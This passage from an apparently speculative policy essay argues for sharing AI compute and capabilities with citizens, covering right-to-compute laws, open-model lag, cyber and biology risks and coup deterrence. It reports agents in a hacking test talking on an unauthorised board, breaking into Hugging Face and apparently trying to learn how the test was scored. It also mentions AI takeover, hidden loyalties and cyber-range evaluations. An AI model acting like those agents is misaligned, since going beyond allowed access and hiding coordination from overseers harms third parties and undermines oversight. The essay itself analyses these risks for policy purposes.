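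Some American states want to protect access to computing by law. Montana was the first jurisdiction in the world to enact a "right to compute", according to the James Madison Institute, which supports the idea. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires any government restriction on privately owning or using computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include hardware, software, networks and services, so the law protects a gaming computer and a data centre in the same way.

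To override the right, the government needs an interest of the highest order in protecting the public, and must have no less restrictive way to achieve it. The Act gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes harmful deepfakes
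- preventing nuisances caused by data-centre buildings and equipment

The list is open-ended. An earlier draft of the Montana legislation required the interest to be in public health or safety, but the legislature removed those words, which gives governments more room to argue for other interests.

The Act would not have helped in either of the 2026 cases. It restrains only state and local bodies and leaves federal law untouched, so Montanans lost Fable 5 along with everyone else. It doesn't restrain private companies, so OpenAI could still have cancelled its contract. It protects use by a resource's "owner or invitees", and a customer remains an invitee only as long as the owner allows. It also doesn't provide anyone with compute. Because it refers to private ownership, it would probably cover a residents' cooperative but might not cover a server owned by the town council.

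A later legislature could also repeal the Act or add exceptions. A constitutional right would be harder to remove, but New Hampshire's proposed amendment, CACR6, had failed by April 2026, according to Local Solutions Support Center's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* (2026).

Critics say these laws mainly protect large companies by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. The Local Solutions Support Center, which campaigns against state limits on local government, counted five right-to-compute proposals in four other states, most of them based on the same model. In Truthout's *As Cities Try to Regulate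 Data Centers, More States Work to Block*, Leslie Zellers, a lawyer at the centre, warns that such limits are nearly impossible to undo once they become law.

The criticism is right that companies that build data centres have the most use for the law, because many cities want to limit data centres and few try to restrict home computers. Small owners could still benefit if, say, a county tried to ban a cooperative's server.

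Montana's law could also obstruct a capability share. A city that required data centres to install citizens' shut-off devices would be restricting how owners use their machines, so it would have to show a compelling interest. The bill originally dealt with shutdowns, and Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", but the enacted version requires only a risk management policy.

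The US Constitution might protect some uses of AI more strongly than others. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'* notes that federal appeals courts have treated computer code as protected speech, but that the computations that steer a driverless car are purely functional. By that reasoning, an agent that writes a pamphlet about official corruption has a stronger claim to protection than one that runs a factory. Free speech rights could then help citizens expose abuse, but would do little to protect the equipment they might threaten to withhold.

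A law against withdrawal would have to apply to both providers and the national government. It could require two months' notice before a provider ended citizens' access, and make any emergency suspension expire after ten days unless an independent court extended it. Companies and ministers would then have to justify keeping people cut off, rather than users having to argue for their access to be restored.

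### How a widely held share can become concentrated

People may also choose to give up control of their compute. Suppose every American adult owned an equal share of Colossus 2. At the price Altman gave in October 2026, each share would cost $245 over five years. At that price, a buyer could acquire the shares of half of all adults for about $33 billion, just over half of what SpaceX paid for Cursor.

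Many people would probably accept such an offer, starting with those behind on their rent. A buyer who wanted to prevent stoppages might offer far more than the compute was worth to its owners.

Renting out an allotment is safer if the owner can end the contract quickly. A resident who rents hers out month to month can join a stoppage when the month ends. If she takes twenty years' rent in advance and gives up the right to cancel, she has effectively sold it. The law could limit rental contracts to thirty days and make any promise not to cancel unenforceable.

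Even short rentals leave owners vulnerable if there is only one large tenant. Suppose an AI company rents 80 per cent of a region's citizen-owned chips. Recalling them all would hurt the company, but the owners would also lose most of their rent, so the side with larger savings would have the advantage. A cooperative could reduce this risk by renting to several companies and putting part of the rent into a strike fund.

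Pooling creates a different risk, because whoever manages the shared chips might ignore the members, take a bribe or sign a long lease the day before a vote. Members can guard against this by keeping the right to move their allotment to another pool at short notice and by requiring a members' vote on any contract longer than a month.

Pools can stop competing with each other even if they stay independent. If thirty cooperatives all used one company's software to schedule jobs and count pledges, a buyer could gain influence over all of them by acquiring that company. Cursor's users, for example, chose it partly because it was neutral between AI companies. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor to compete with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google in coding agents, and that the two were already training a model together. SpaceX gained control of the tool without its users selling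 anything. A designer should therefore check who owns the software and services that the pools share.

### Why a ban on sales can backfire

People could get round a ban on transfers by selling their passwords, borrowing against their allotments or taking payment to follow someone's instructions. To catch them, an inspector would need to know who uses each allotment, for what, and who pays them. Those records would also show who had pledged to join a stoppage. An inspector with power to freeze suspicious accounts could freeze thousands of them just before a shut-off and admit the mistake only afterwards.

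Secret pledges help protect owners from coercion, and they also partly address the problem of companies paying people not to pledge. A company could still offer the money, but if nobody could get a receipt, it couldn't tell whether people had kept the bargain.

Secrecy doesn't prevent people from selling the use of their compute, because the buyer can see whether the machines are running its work. The law could therefore let people rent out their computing time freely but void any contract that transfers their right to stop the machine.

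Regulators could then concentrate on large buyers. They might require anyone who controls more than 2 per cent of citizens' compute to disclose it, and cap each buyer at 5 per cent. They would need to inspect at most fifty buyers, instead of monitoring 270 million adults. Some buyers would escape by hiding behind front companies, but that may be better than a complete ban that gives one agency a record of everyone's political plans.

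### How far open models trail

A share that nobody withdraws or buys can still become less useful. This risk is easiest to measure for open-weight models. Researchers typically measure the lag by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding how much earlier a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, first reached that score.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 points on the index. For the period since January 2026, it put the lag at four months and 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A one-month change between two averages is too small to show that open models are falling steadily further behind.

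The lag is longer in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute has estimated it at four to seven months for cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open models were also about seven months behind on a test using 60 photos of people's progress assembling IKEA furniture. A town that wants a model to defend its server should use the cyber figure, since an average over many subjects would understate the lag.

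The measured lag also depends on the method. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, used a different index and measured each model's lag at its release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. After release, the lag grows until the next open model appears. If that took three months, users of GLM-5.2 would be 6.4 months behind just before they could upgrade.

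Open models have been much further behind in the past, taking more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. The first really capable open model trained to reason step by step, DeepSeek-R1, came about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The lag depends on how quickly a few developers can catch up and whether they keep publishing their weights. If they stopped publishing, people could keep their copies but would fall another month behind every month. OpenAI's decision to withhold new models from Cursor had the same effect on a smaller scale, leaving users with the models they already had while others got newer ones.

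### From months to capability

How much a lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure of progress is the length of the tasks that models can manage, meaning the time a skilled person would need for them. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the ratio between the frontier and the older model is

ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Lag behind the frontier | Length doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
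|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 months | 2 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 16 months | 4.9 | 16 | 256 |

The bottom row shows the position one year after open releases stopped, if open models had been four months behind at the time.

Suppose the frontier model can manage an audit that would take a person 40 hours, and the length of task it can manage doubles every four months. A model four months behind could manage 20 hours of the work at a time, and one seven months behind about 12. The town could still do the audit by dividing it into two or four parts and having someone check each result, which would take some staff time. Dividing it into 256 parts would be impractical.

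The calculation assumes that open models trail by as many months on long tasks as on general tests, but the lag on long tasks could be longer or shorter. Even a constant lag offers only limited reassurance, because faster progress would widen the gap in capability. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the ratio at a four-month lag would rise from 2 to 4.

### Unreleased models and unequal numbers of chips

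The published lags compare models that outsiders can test, but a developer may have a better one it has not released. If that model were three months ahead of the developer's public one, an open model four months behind the public one would be seven months behind the unreleased one. With a four-month doubling time, the ratio would rise from 2 to 3.4.

Some customers may also get a stronger version than the public does. Anthropic built Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same underlying model, but gave Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Comparing the town's model with Fable 5 would therefore understate how far the town lags behind those partners in cyber work.

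The other side may also run far more agents. If a model needs eight chips, Colossus 2 could run about 79,000 copies at once, and the 40 chips the town keeps for residents could run five. Suppose the country's cooperatives run 1,000 agents in total, the government runs 9,000, and each agent can check one contract or one computer program a day. Citizens could audit 9,000 government contracts in nine days, which is soon enough if they only need the results before an election. But if both sides were searching 9,000 programs for a security flaw, the government would finish in a day, and citizens might not find the flaw for more than a week.

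Growth elsewhere can shrink a share that looked large at the start. If citizens owned a tenth of the country's computing capacity, and total capacity doubled every year while theirs stayed the same, they would own 1.25 per cent after three years. Companies could then use spare machines to cover a stoppage that would once have threatened a tenth of national AI output. A scheme should therefore promise a percentage of total capacity, measured by the work the chips can do, and add new machines every year to maintain it.

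### When an older model is good enough

A fixed level of capability is enough when other people's AI doesn't make the task harder. A model that can keep a cooperative's accounts or explain how to repair a water pump can still do so after a better one appears. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic found that even Haiku 4.5, one of its small older models, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability. That result comes from the company's own tests of a single vulnerability, but it suggests that some technical jobs don't need a frontier model.

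An older model does less to hold down a supplier's prices. The accountant with her own model would pay at most 30 dollars a month for a hosted one. If improvements made the hosted model worth another 100 dollars a month to her, the supplier could charge up to 130. Her own model would still do her work as well as before, but it would give her less bargaining power.

Parity matters most when the other side can respond with its own AI. An agent negotiating with an insurer needs to be roughly as good as the insurer's agent, and a program that detects forged documents has to keep up with the programs that forge them. A modest model might be enough to write a tax appeal while human officials read it, but a citizen might need a much better one once the tax office uses agents to look for weaknesses in the argument. A designer should therefore list the tasks citizens need AI for and mark those that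 involve an opponent.

Rules can make parity less necessary. A court could limit each side to fifty pages, so a government with nine times as many agents couldn't overwhelm its opponent with documents. It could also give the weaker side more time and require both to disclose their evidence early. An attacker who breaks into computers won't follow such rules, so a cooperative that can't get near-frontier help with cyber defence should keep as much of its shut-off system as possible off the internet.

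## Weigh the security costs and decide who may hold what

A model that finds weaknesses in a cooperative's shut-off system for engineers to repair could also find them for an attacker. Spreading capability therefore creates a security risk. A designer should estimate that risk separately for each capability, because citizens may have little use for some of the most dangerous ones.

### Count only the harm that the scheme adds

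Attackers already have search engines, criminal forums and other people's AI models. The cost of a scheme is the extra harm that it makes possible, which a designer can estimate by comparing expected harm with and without it:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage from each success

Suppose criminals attack hospital computers 200 times a year, succeed 5 per cent of the time and do 2 million dollars of damage with each success. The expected harm is 20 million dollars a year. If a newly released model raised the number of attempts to 250 and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected harm would double to 40 million dollars. But if hospitals also used the model to repair their software, and this cut the success rate of those 250 attempts to 4 per cent, the expected harm would be 20 million dollars, the same as before the release.

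If another developer was going to release an equally capable model five months later, the scheme would only bring the harm forward by five months. At 20 million dollars a year, that would cost about 8 million.

Average expected deaths are less useful when the worst outcome is a pandemic, because nobody knows how likely it is. If the chance of 10 million deaths is one in a thousand, the average is 10,000 deaths, but if it is one in a million, the average is 10. A designer may reasonably refuse to release a capability with that kind of risk even if the average looks tolerable.

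The risk also depends on what people receive. The right to stop a chip does not help anyone make a weapon, and a few minutes of computing time a day adds little to what a criminal can already rent. A company that hosts an agent can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Open-weight models carry the most risk because nobody can supervise their use.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Half had only the internet, while the others also had the latest models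 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to show that AI helped or hindered them. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. AI was less useful for assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

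After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have somewhat reduced novices' chances of success or more than doubled them. They had planned the trial assuming that 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few people did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

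The organisers also provided a working laboratory and all the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker with scientific training might get more out of a model than these beginners did, by asking better questions and noticing its mistakes.

The trial's main limitation is its age. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the end. Since open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by a few months on general tests, anyone can probably now download a better model than most of those in the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. A designer should repeat the experiment with the model the scheme would release.

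### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The evidence on hacking is more recent and more worrying. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks with weaknesses built in. One range requires 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second range, which includes industrial control systems, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range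 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Open-weight models had not got that far. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. But a full-length attempt cost about 46 dollars, so attackers with a capable open model could afford many attempts. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

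Real targets may be harder to attack than the test network, where the models started with access, nobody was defending, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results therefore do not show that a model could break into a well-defended bank. They are more relevant to a small hospital, or to a town cooperative with one technician and out-of-date software. The people a capability share is meant to help could thus be among the easiest targets.

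### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up these options. People can copy the files, share them, run them on private machines and remove the safeguards trained into the model. If someone later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone use it.

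Open weights are attractive as a capability share because a government can't take the model away from citizens who oppose it. They are also a security risk, because the government can't take the model away from criminals either.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The chips that run large models are an obvious candidate, but a government that decided who could use them would also have power over the citizens' cooperatives.

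Because releasing a model is irreversible, a designer should test it first and start with revocable access. But each month of testing puts the released model another month behind the frontier.

### The dispute over open weights

On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter against restricting open-weight models. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft. By the following Monday, Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed.

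The letter admits that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders still need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model that its developer missed. If society relied on a few closed models, one theft or hidden failure could do great damage. The letter also calls for more compute for researchers and start-ups. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software and would profit from free models, but that doesn't make the argument about defence wrong.

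Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a company statement that he had ever sought a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals. He wants every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release.

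Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, because sufficiently capable models might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine could take years. The Next Web counters that Anthropic made the letter's argument on its own behalf in June, when the government restricted Fable 5. Anthropic said then that weaker models could find the same software vulnerabilities. The two positions are compatible if hacking and biology differ, since a company can send a software fix to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine takes much longer to distribute.

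The American government has not settled its policy on open models. In August 2026 the White House was planning a voluntary review of advanced models that would exempt lower-cost open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but have not restricted those models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. In December a software trade group was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). A scheme that relies on open models should have a plan in case the rules change.

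### Should governments wait for a small disaster?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues against campaigning for restrictions now, because people hate preparing for a disaster but readily accept restrictions after a small one. He thinks campaigners should save their influence for dangers where waiting for the first sign would be too late. He includes a takeover by a superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready to act.

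Alexander thinks criminal misuse of open models is different. If criminals used them to do billions of dollars of damage, governments would act long before the internet collapsed. Terrorists with biological weapons are rarer and usually incompetent, and in Wikipedia's list of such attacks, the median one by a non-state group killed nobody. AI would make these attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly. He expects that governments would ban open weights after the first few deaths from an AI-assisted attack.

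His own strongest objection is that AI may improve so fast, and biological attacks may be so rare, that no small attack happens before far deadlier ones become possible. Going from twice as deadly to a thousand times as deadly takes about nine doublings, which would take three years if AI doubled the deadliness of attacks every four months. With one serious attempt every five years on average, the chance of no attempt in that time would be 55 per cent. If the doubling took two months, the chance would be 74 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast AI makes such attacks deadlier.

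Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments. With one serious attempt a year, the chance of three years without any would fall to 5 per cent. But a ban would come after people had downloaded the models. Although it could keep the next generation off the internet, others could still get the model that helped the first attacker.

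Waiting is especially risky for a capability share. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that a disaster would make people accept a centralisation of AI that they would reject today. The proposals that worry Drago and Laine include a single government project for all advanced AI development and a global authority that could decide which models anyone may train. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a society where everyone wears a camera and microphone so that the authorities can prevent mass destruction. Alexander agrees with Drago and Laine that a disaster would probably bring restrictions. Alexander is willing to let that happen, but the restrictions could end the scheme for a town whose agents run on an open model.

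Drago and Laine therefore want governments to fund defences on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines. Companies that make DNA to order would check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. Wastewater monitoring would detect new outbreaks, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would kill germs in the air. AI could rewrite old, insecure software, starting with software that controls physical infrastructure. These defences would help whether an attacker used an open model, a closed model or no AI at all.

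If defences come first, governments may never consider them finished, and citizens could lose their leverage in the meantime. A law could avoid this by setting a specific test for each capability. For instance, citizens' cooperatives might get a strong cyber model once hospitals and power companies had fixed the flaws it found, or after six months unless an independent court agreed to a delay. The government could distribute compute and shut-off rights without waiting, since they don't depend on a dangerous model.

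### The breach at Hugging Face

A dangerous model can do harm even when it is kept inside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

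Restricting the public's access would not have prevented this, because the agents belonged to the developer. A designer should therefore include accidents and abuse inside laboratories when estimating the risks of keeping capability concentrated. Releasing the same agents would not necessarily have been safer. OpenAI could contain them because it controlled the machines they ran on. A thousand separate users might have had similar accidents, with nobody able to stop them all.

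### How many people should hold a dangerous capability?

Concentration also makes it easier for one person or a small group to take over. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare this danger with proliferation risk. If only they have access to a powerful capability, nobody else may be able to resist them. Giving everyone access lets people check one another, but it also gives the capability to terrorists and hostile states. Sharing it among several trusted bodies reduces the risk of a takeover and creates less proliferation risk than giving it to everyone.

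An invented example shows why a few holders might be enough. Suppose each holder has a 20 per cent chance of supporting a seizure of power and a 1 per cent chance a year of letting the capability leak. Any one holder can block the seizure by refusing to support it.

| Number of holders | Chance that all would support a seizure | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3% |
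| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 18% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 63% |

Going from one holder to five removes nearly all the risk of a seizure and makes a leak about five times as likely. Adding more holders after that mostly increases the risk of a leak.

The calculation assumes that the holders decide independently. If there were a 10 per cent chance that one person secretly controlled all five, the risk of a seizure would be about 2 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Five agencies whose heads all serve at a president's pleasure may therefore offer little more protection than one. Each holder must also be able to block a seizure, and for that it may need its own copy of the system or a key that the system can't run without.

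Forethought warns that locking a capability away from everyone works only if nobody can bypass the lock. If a company's chief executive could, one person would hold the capability without anyone else knowing.

### Which capabilities to share, and with whom

Forethought recommends sharing strategic ability most widely, including planning, forecasting, persuasion and much of the work of lawyers and campaign managers. A president who alone had a superhuman AI adviser could use it to help win elections by a landslide and find loopholes in the constitution. If everyone had one, his opponents could prepare for the same moves, and the public would get better legal and political advice. Where publishing a model would do serious harm, the developer should still give the same access to its board and staff, auditors, every political party and trusted foreign governments. Equal access to a model is not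 enough if one side can run far more copies, so computing power has to be shared as well.

Cyber capabilities should go first to the people who protect critical systems, including those of AI companies and the armed forces. Others should get them after these defenders have repaired the worst flaws. Several parties should monitor the defenders, because a defender who finds a flaw could exploit it instead of reporting it.

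Military capabilities should never become public. Private companies should not develop weapons that could support a coup without government supervision, and both the legislature and the executive should oversee the government's own work. No one person should command enough autonomous weapons to take over. Different officers might control separate groups of weapons, or large operations might require approval from several people.

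Independent auditors and staff in several teams should have access to automated AI researchers. Otherwise an executive could use them to build a system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve its institution but serves one person. Auditors with much weaker tools might never discover it.

| Capability | Who would hold it | What citizens could do with it themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | The public, where possible | Expose abuse, plan campaigns and negotiate |
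| Cyber | Defenders of critical systems first, then others | Protect their cooperatives, after a delay |
| Military | Government bodies that oversee one another | Nothing directly |
| AI research | Laboratory staff and independent auditors | Nothing directly |

Forethought's list omits biology because the report is about capabilities that help someone seize a country. Biology is an easier decision for a citizens' scheme, because people need no help with dangerous viruses to audit a budget, run a farm or organise a stoppage. Removing that knowledge from a public model would take away almost none of their bargaining power. But it is technically difficult, because a developer has to remove the knowledge without ruining the model for doctors, and in a way that users cannot easily reverse. Amodei mentions research on modular training as one promising method.

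Cyber capability is a harder choice because citizens do need it. A cooperative that cannot test its own shut-off devices has to take the operator's word that they are secure. The state could let the cooperative's engineers use a strong model on a monitored server without giving them a copy. If the cooperative might one day oppose the state itself, a court or an independent auditor should keep the monitoring records.

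### How companies have staged their releases

Two releases in 2026 partly followed the recommendation to help defenders first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with companies and rival AI laboratories. The later, stronger version also went to partners, according to The Decoder. AISI, a government body, had access too, so it could check the company's claims about the model's abilities.

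OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users soon afterwards. The public version refused advanced hacking requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. This is closer to sorting access by capability, because the public could get better planning and legal advice before the hacking risk was under control. If a company withholds a whole model because it is good at hacking, people without access also fall behind on strategy.

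Both companies chose who would get access, and either could reverse its decision. Forethought's proposal would go further by having outsiders with different interests share both the capability and the oversight. A company's own customers may be slow to challenge it.

A developer that holds back a model also cannot guarantee defenders much time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 came within the margin of error of Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and OpenAI and Anthropic brought out the two models in the same month. Two developers at the same level make it harder for either to dominate, but defenders then depend on both being careful. If open models continued to trail by four to seven months, downloadable models would have matched Mythos Preview's April abilities between August and November. AISI cautions that open models may not make such a large jump on that schedule.

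A staged release might also never reach the public. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that could prevent this. AI companies would receive the protection from competition law that they want so they can cooperate against theft and other security threats. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The proposal is meant to help compete with China, but it would also suit a capability share, because a cooperative could plan its upgrades around the schedule. A failed evaluation should lead to a limited version or a new test date, so that one cautious evaluator could not block the supply indefinitely.

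### Leverage for citizens, or new guardians?

Suppose a legislature, a court, an auditor, a regulator and an AI company share control of the most dangerous systems. One of them could refuse to help a president who wanted to cancel an election. But if the president and the legislature lawfully ended the citizens' dividend, the others would have no reason to interfere. The auditor, for example, would be checking for secret loyalties, not benefit cuts, so all five could do their jobs properly while citizens became poorer.

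Sharing power among institutions can protect a constitution without giving citizens bargaining power. Citizens gain leverage only if they can penalize those institutions for ignoring them. In fair elections they can vote out legislators, but they can't vote out an auditor whom a company pays.

How guardians are appointed and removed matters as much as how many there are. Citizens could elect some directly and dismiss them between elections. A petition signed by 2 per cent of adults could force an audit, and the auditor would have to publish the result with only security details removed. Regional cooperatives could have seats on the body that supervises cyber and AI research systems, with the power to delay a major decision until an independent court had reviewed it.

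Citizens also need to know what the guardians are supposed to do, even if some details have to stay secret. Voters cannot punish an official for breaking a rule they have never seen. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted in October 2026 that the US government had not published its framework for vetting advanced models. Outsiders could not be sure which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

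The town with 100 chips could hold most of what it needs. It could run an open-weight model with strong legal and planning skills, and its regional cooperative could use a monitored cyber model to test the shut-off devices. Its residents would have no access to weapons systems or the most advanced AI research tools, but they could vote for some of the people who supervise those systems and tools. If those supervisors failed, the residents could still recall the 60 chips they rent out, without asking the supervisors for permission.

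## Test whether distributed capability would deter a seizure of power

When residents recall rented chips, they put pressure on a government that expects to keep dealing with them. Someone seizing power may not bargain at all, and may have won before the residents finish counting their pledges. To deter such a person, a scheme has to make the attempt look not worth the risk before it starts. A scheme that can't do this might still slow an attempt or help people reverse it afterwards.

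### When an attempt stops looking worthwhile

Citizens' capability can deter a plotter only if all of these conditions hold:

- Somebody detects the attempt while there is still time to act.
- Citizens' tools keep working during the attempt, even if the plotter cuts off electricity and networks.
- Enough people are willing to use the tools, despite the risk of arrest or lost income.
- Those people can act together.
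- The plotter expects all this. A secret shut-off device might help to defeat a coup, but it cannot deter one.

A plotter who cares about the average outcome will compare what success would bring with what failure would cost. Call the gain from success G and the loss from failure L, both measured against not trying. The attempt is worthwhile if

chance of success > L ÷ (G + L)

If G is 100 and L is 50, the threshold is one third. If citizens cut the plotter's chance of success from 60 per cent to 45 per cent, failure would be more likely than success, but the plotter would still gain 17.5 on average. If they cut it to 30 per cent, the plotter would lose 5 on average and would do better not to try.

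Harsher consequences for failure can have the same effect. With a 45 per cent chance of success, this plotter would give up if the loss from failure, L, were more than about 82. But some plotters have little to lose. A president who expects to go to prison after leaving office might put L at only 10, and would then attempt a seizure if the chance of success were above about 9 per cent.

Small reductions in the chance of success can still deter some people. A plotter with as much to lose as to gain needs a chance above 50 per cent, so the cut from 60 to 45 per cent would deter them. Forethought suggests that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would act if an easy opportunity came along but would not work to create one.

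A weakness in any one condition can undermine deterrence even if the others hold. In a hypothetical case, citizens' resistance would cut a plotter's chance of success from 60 per cent to 10 per cent if the first four conditions held, but would have no effect if any of them failed. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all four hold only 41 per cent of the time, and the plotter's overall chance of success is still about 40 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it falls to 27 per cent. A popular and well-organised movement could therefore fail to deter a plotter if its members' phones would stop working once the seizure began.

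Capozza, in *When Coups Win*, uses similar reasoning to explain why about half of coup attempts succeed. Plotters wait until their chances justify the risk of execution. When coups become harder, fewer people attempt them, but those who go ahead succeed about as often as before. If that is right, someone designing a deterrent cannot judge it by the share of coups that fail. They would need to know how many attempts it prevented, which nobody can count directly.

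### Officers back the side they expect to win

Much of what researchers know about how coups unfold comes from Singh's *Seizing power*, which draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers do not want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so they support whichever side they expect other officers to support.

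*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of Singh's book, reports that most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. An unpopular government can therefore survive because each officer expects the rest to obey it, and it can fall quickly if that expectation changes.

Plotters try to make a coup look widely supported by seizing a radio or television station and announcing that the senior commanders have already joined them. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, describes another method from Singh's book in his interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters call the top officers to a meeting, tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each officer concludes that the others are on board. Davidson thinks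 a tenth of an army could succeed this way even if most of the rest opposed the coup, because the opponents would not know that they were a majority.

The findings on coups are discouraging for citizens. Orbach summarises them as showing that civilians matter little unless they can influence officers, and that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup. In Capozza's model, a plotter needs arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, and extra supporters without these add nothing.

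Orbach thinks Singh goes too far. Seven of the eight coups Singh examined in detail took place in Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, so they omit some revealing earlier cases. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers led by junior officers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. Some senior generals sympathised with the revolt until the emperor, whose authority the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to suppress it. Beliefs about who has the right to rule can therefore shape what officers expect of one another.

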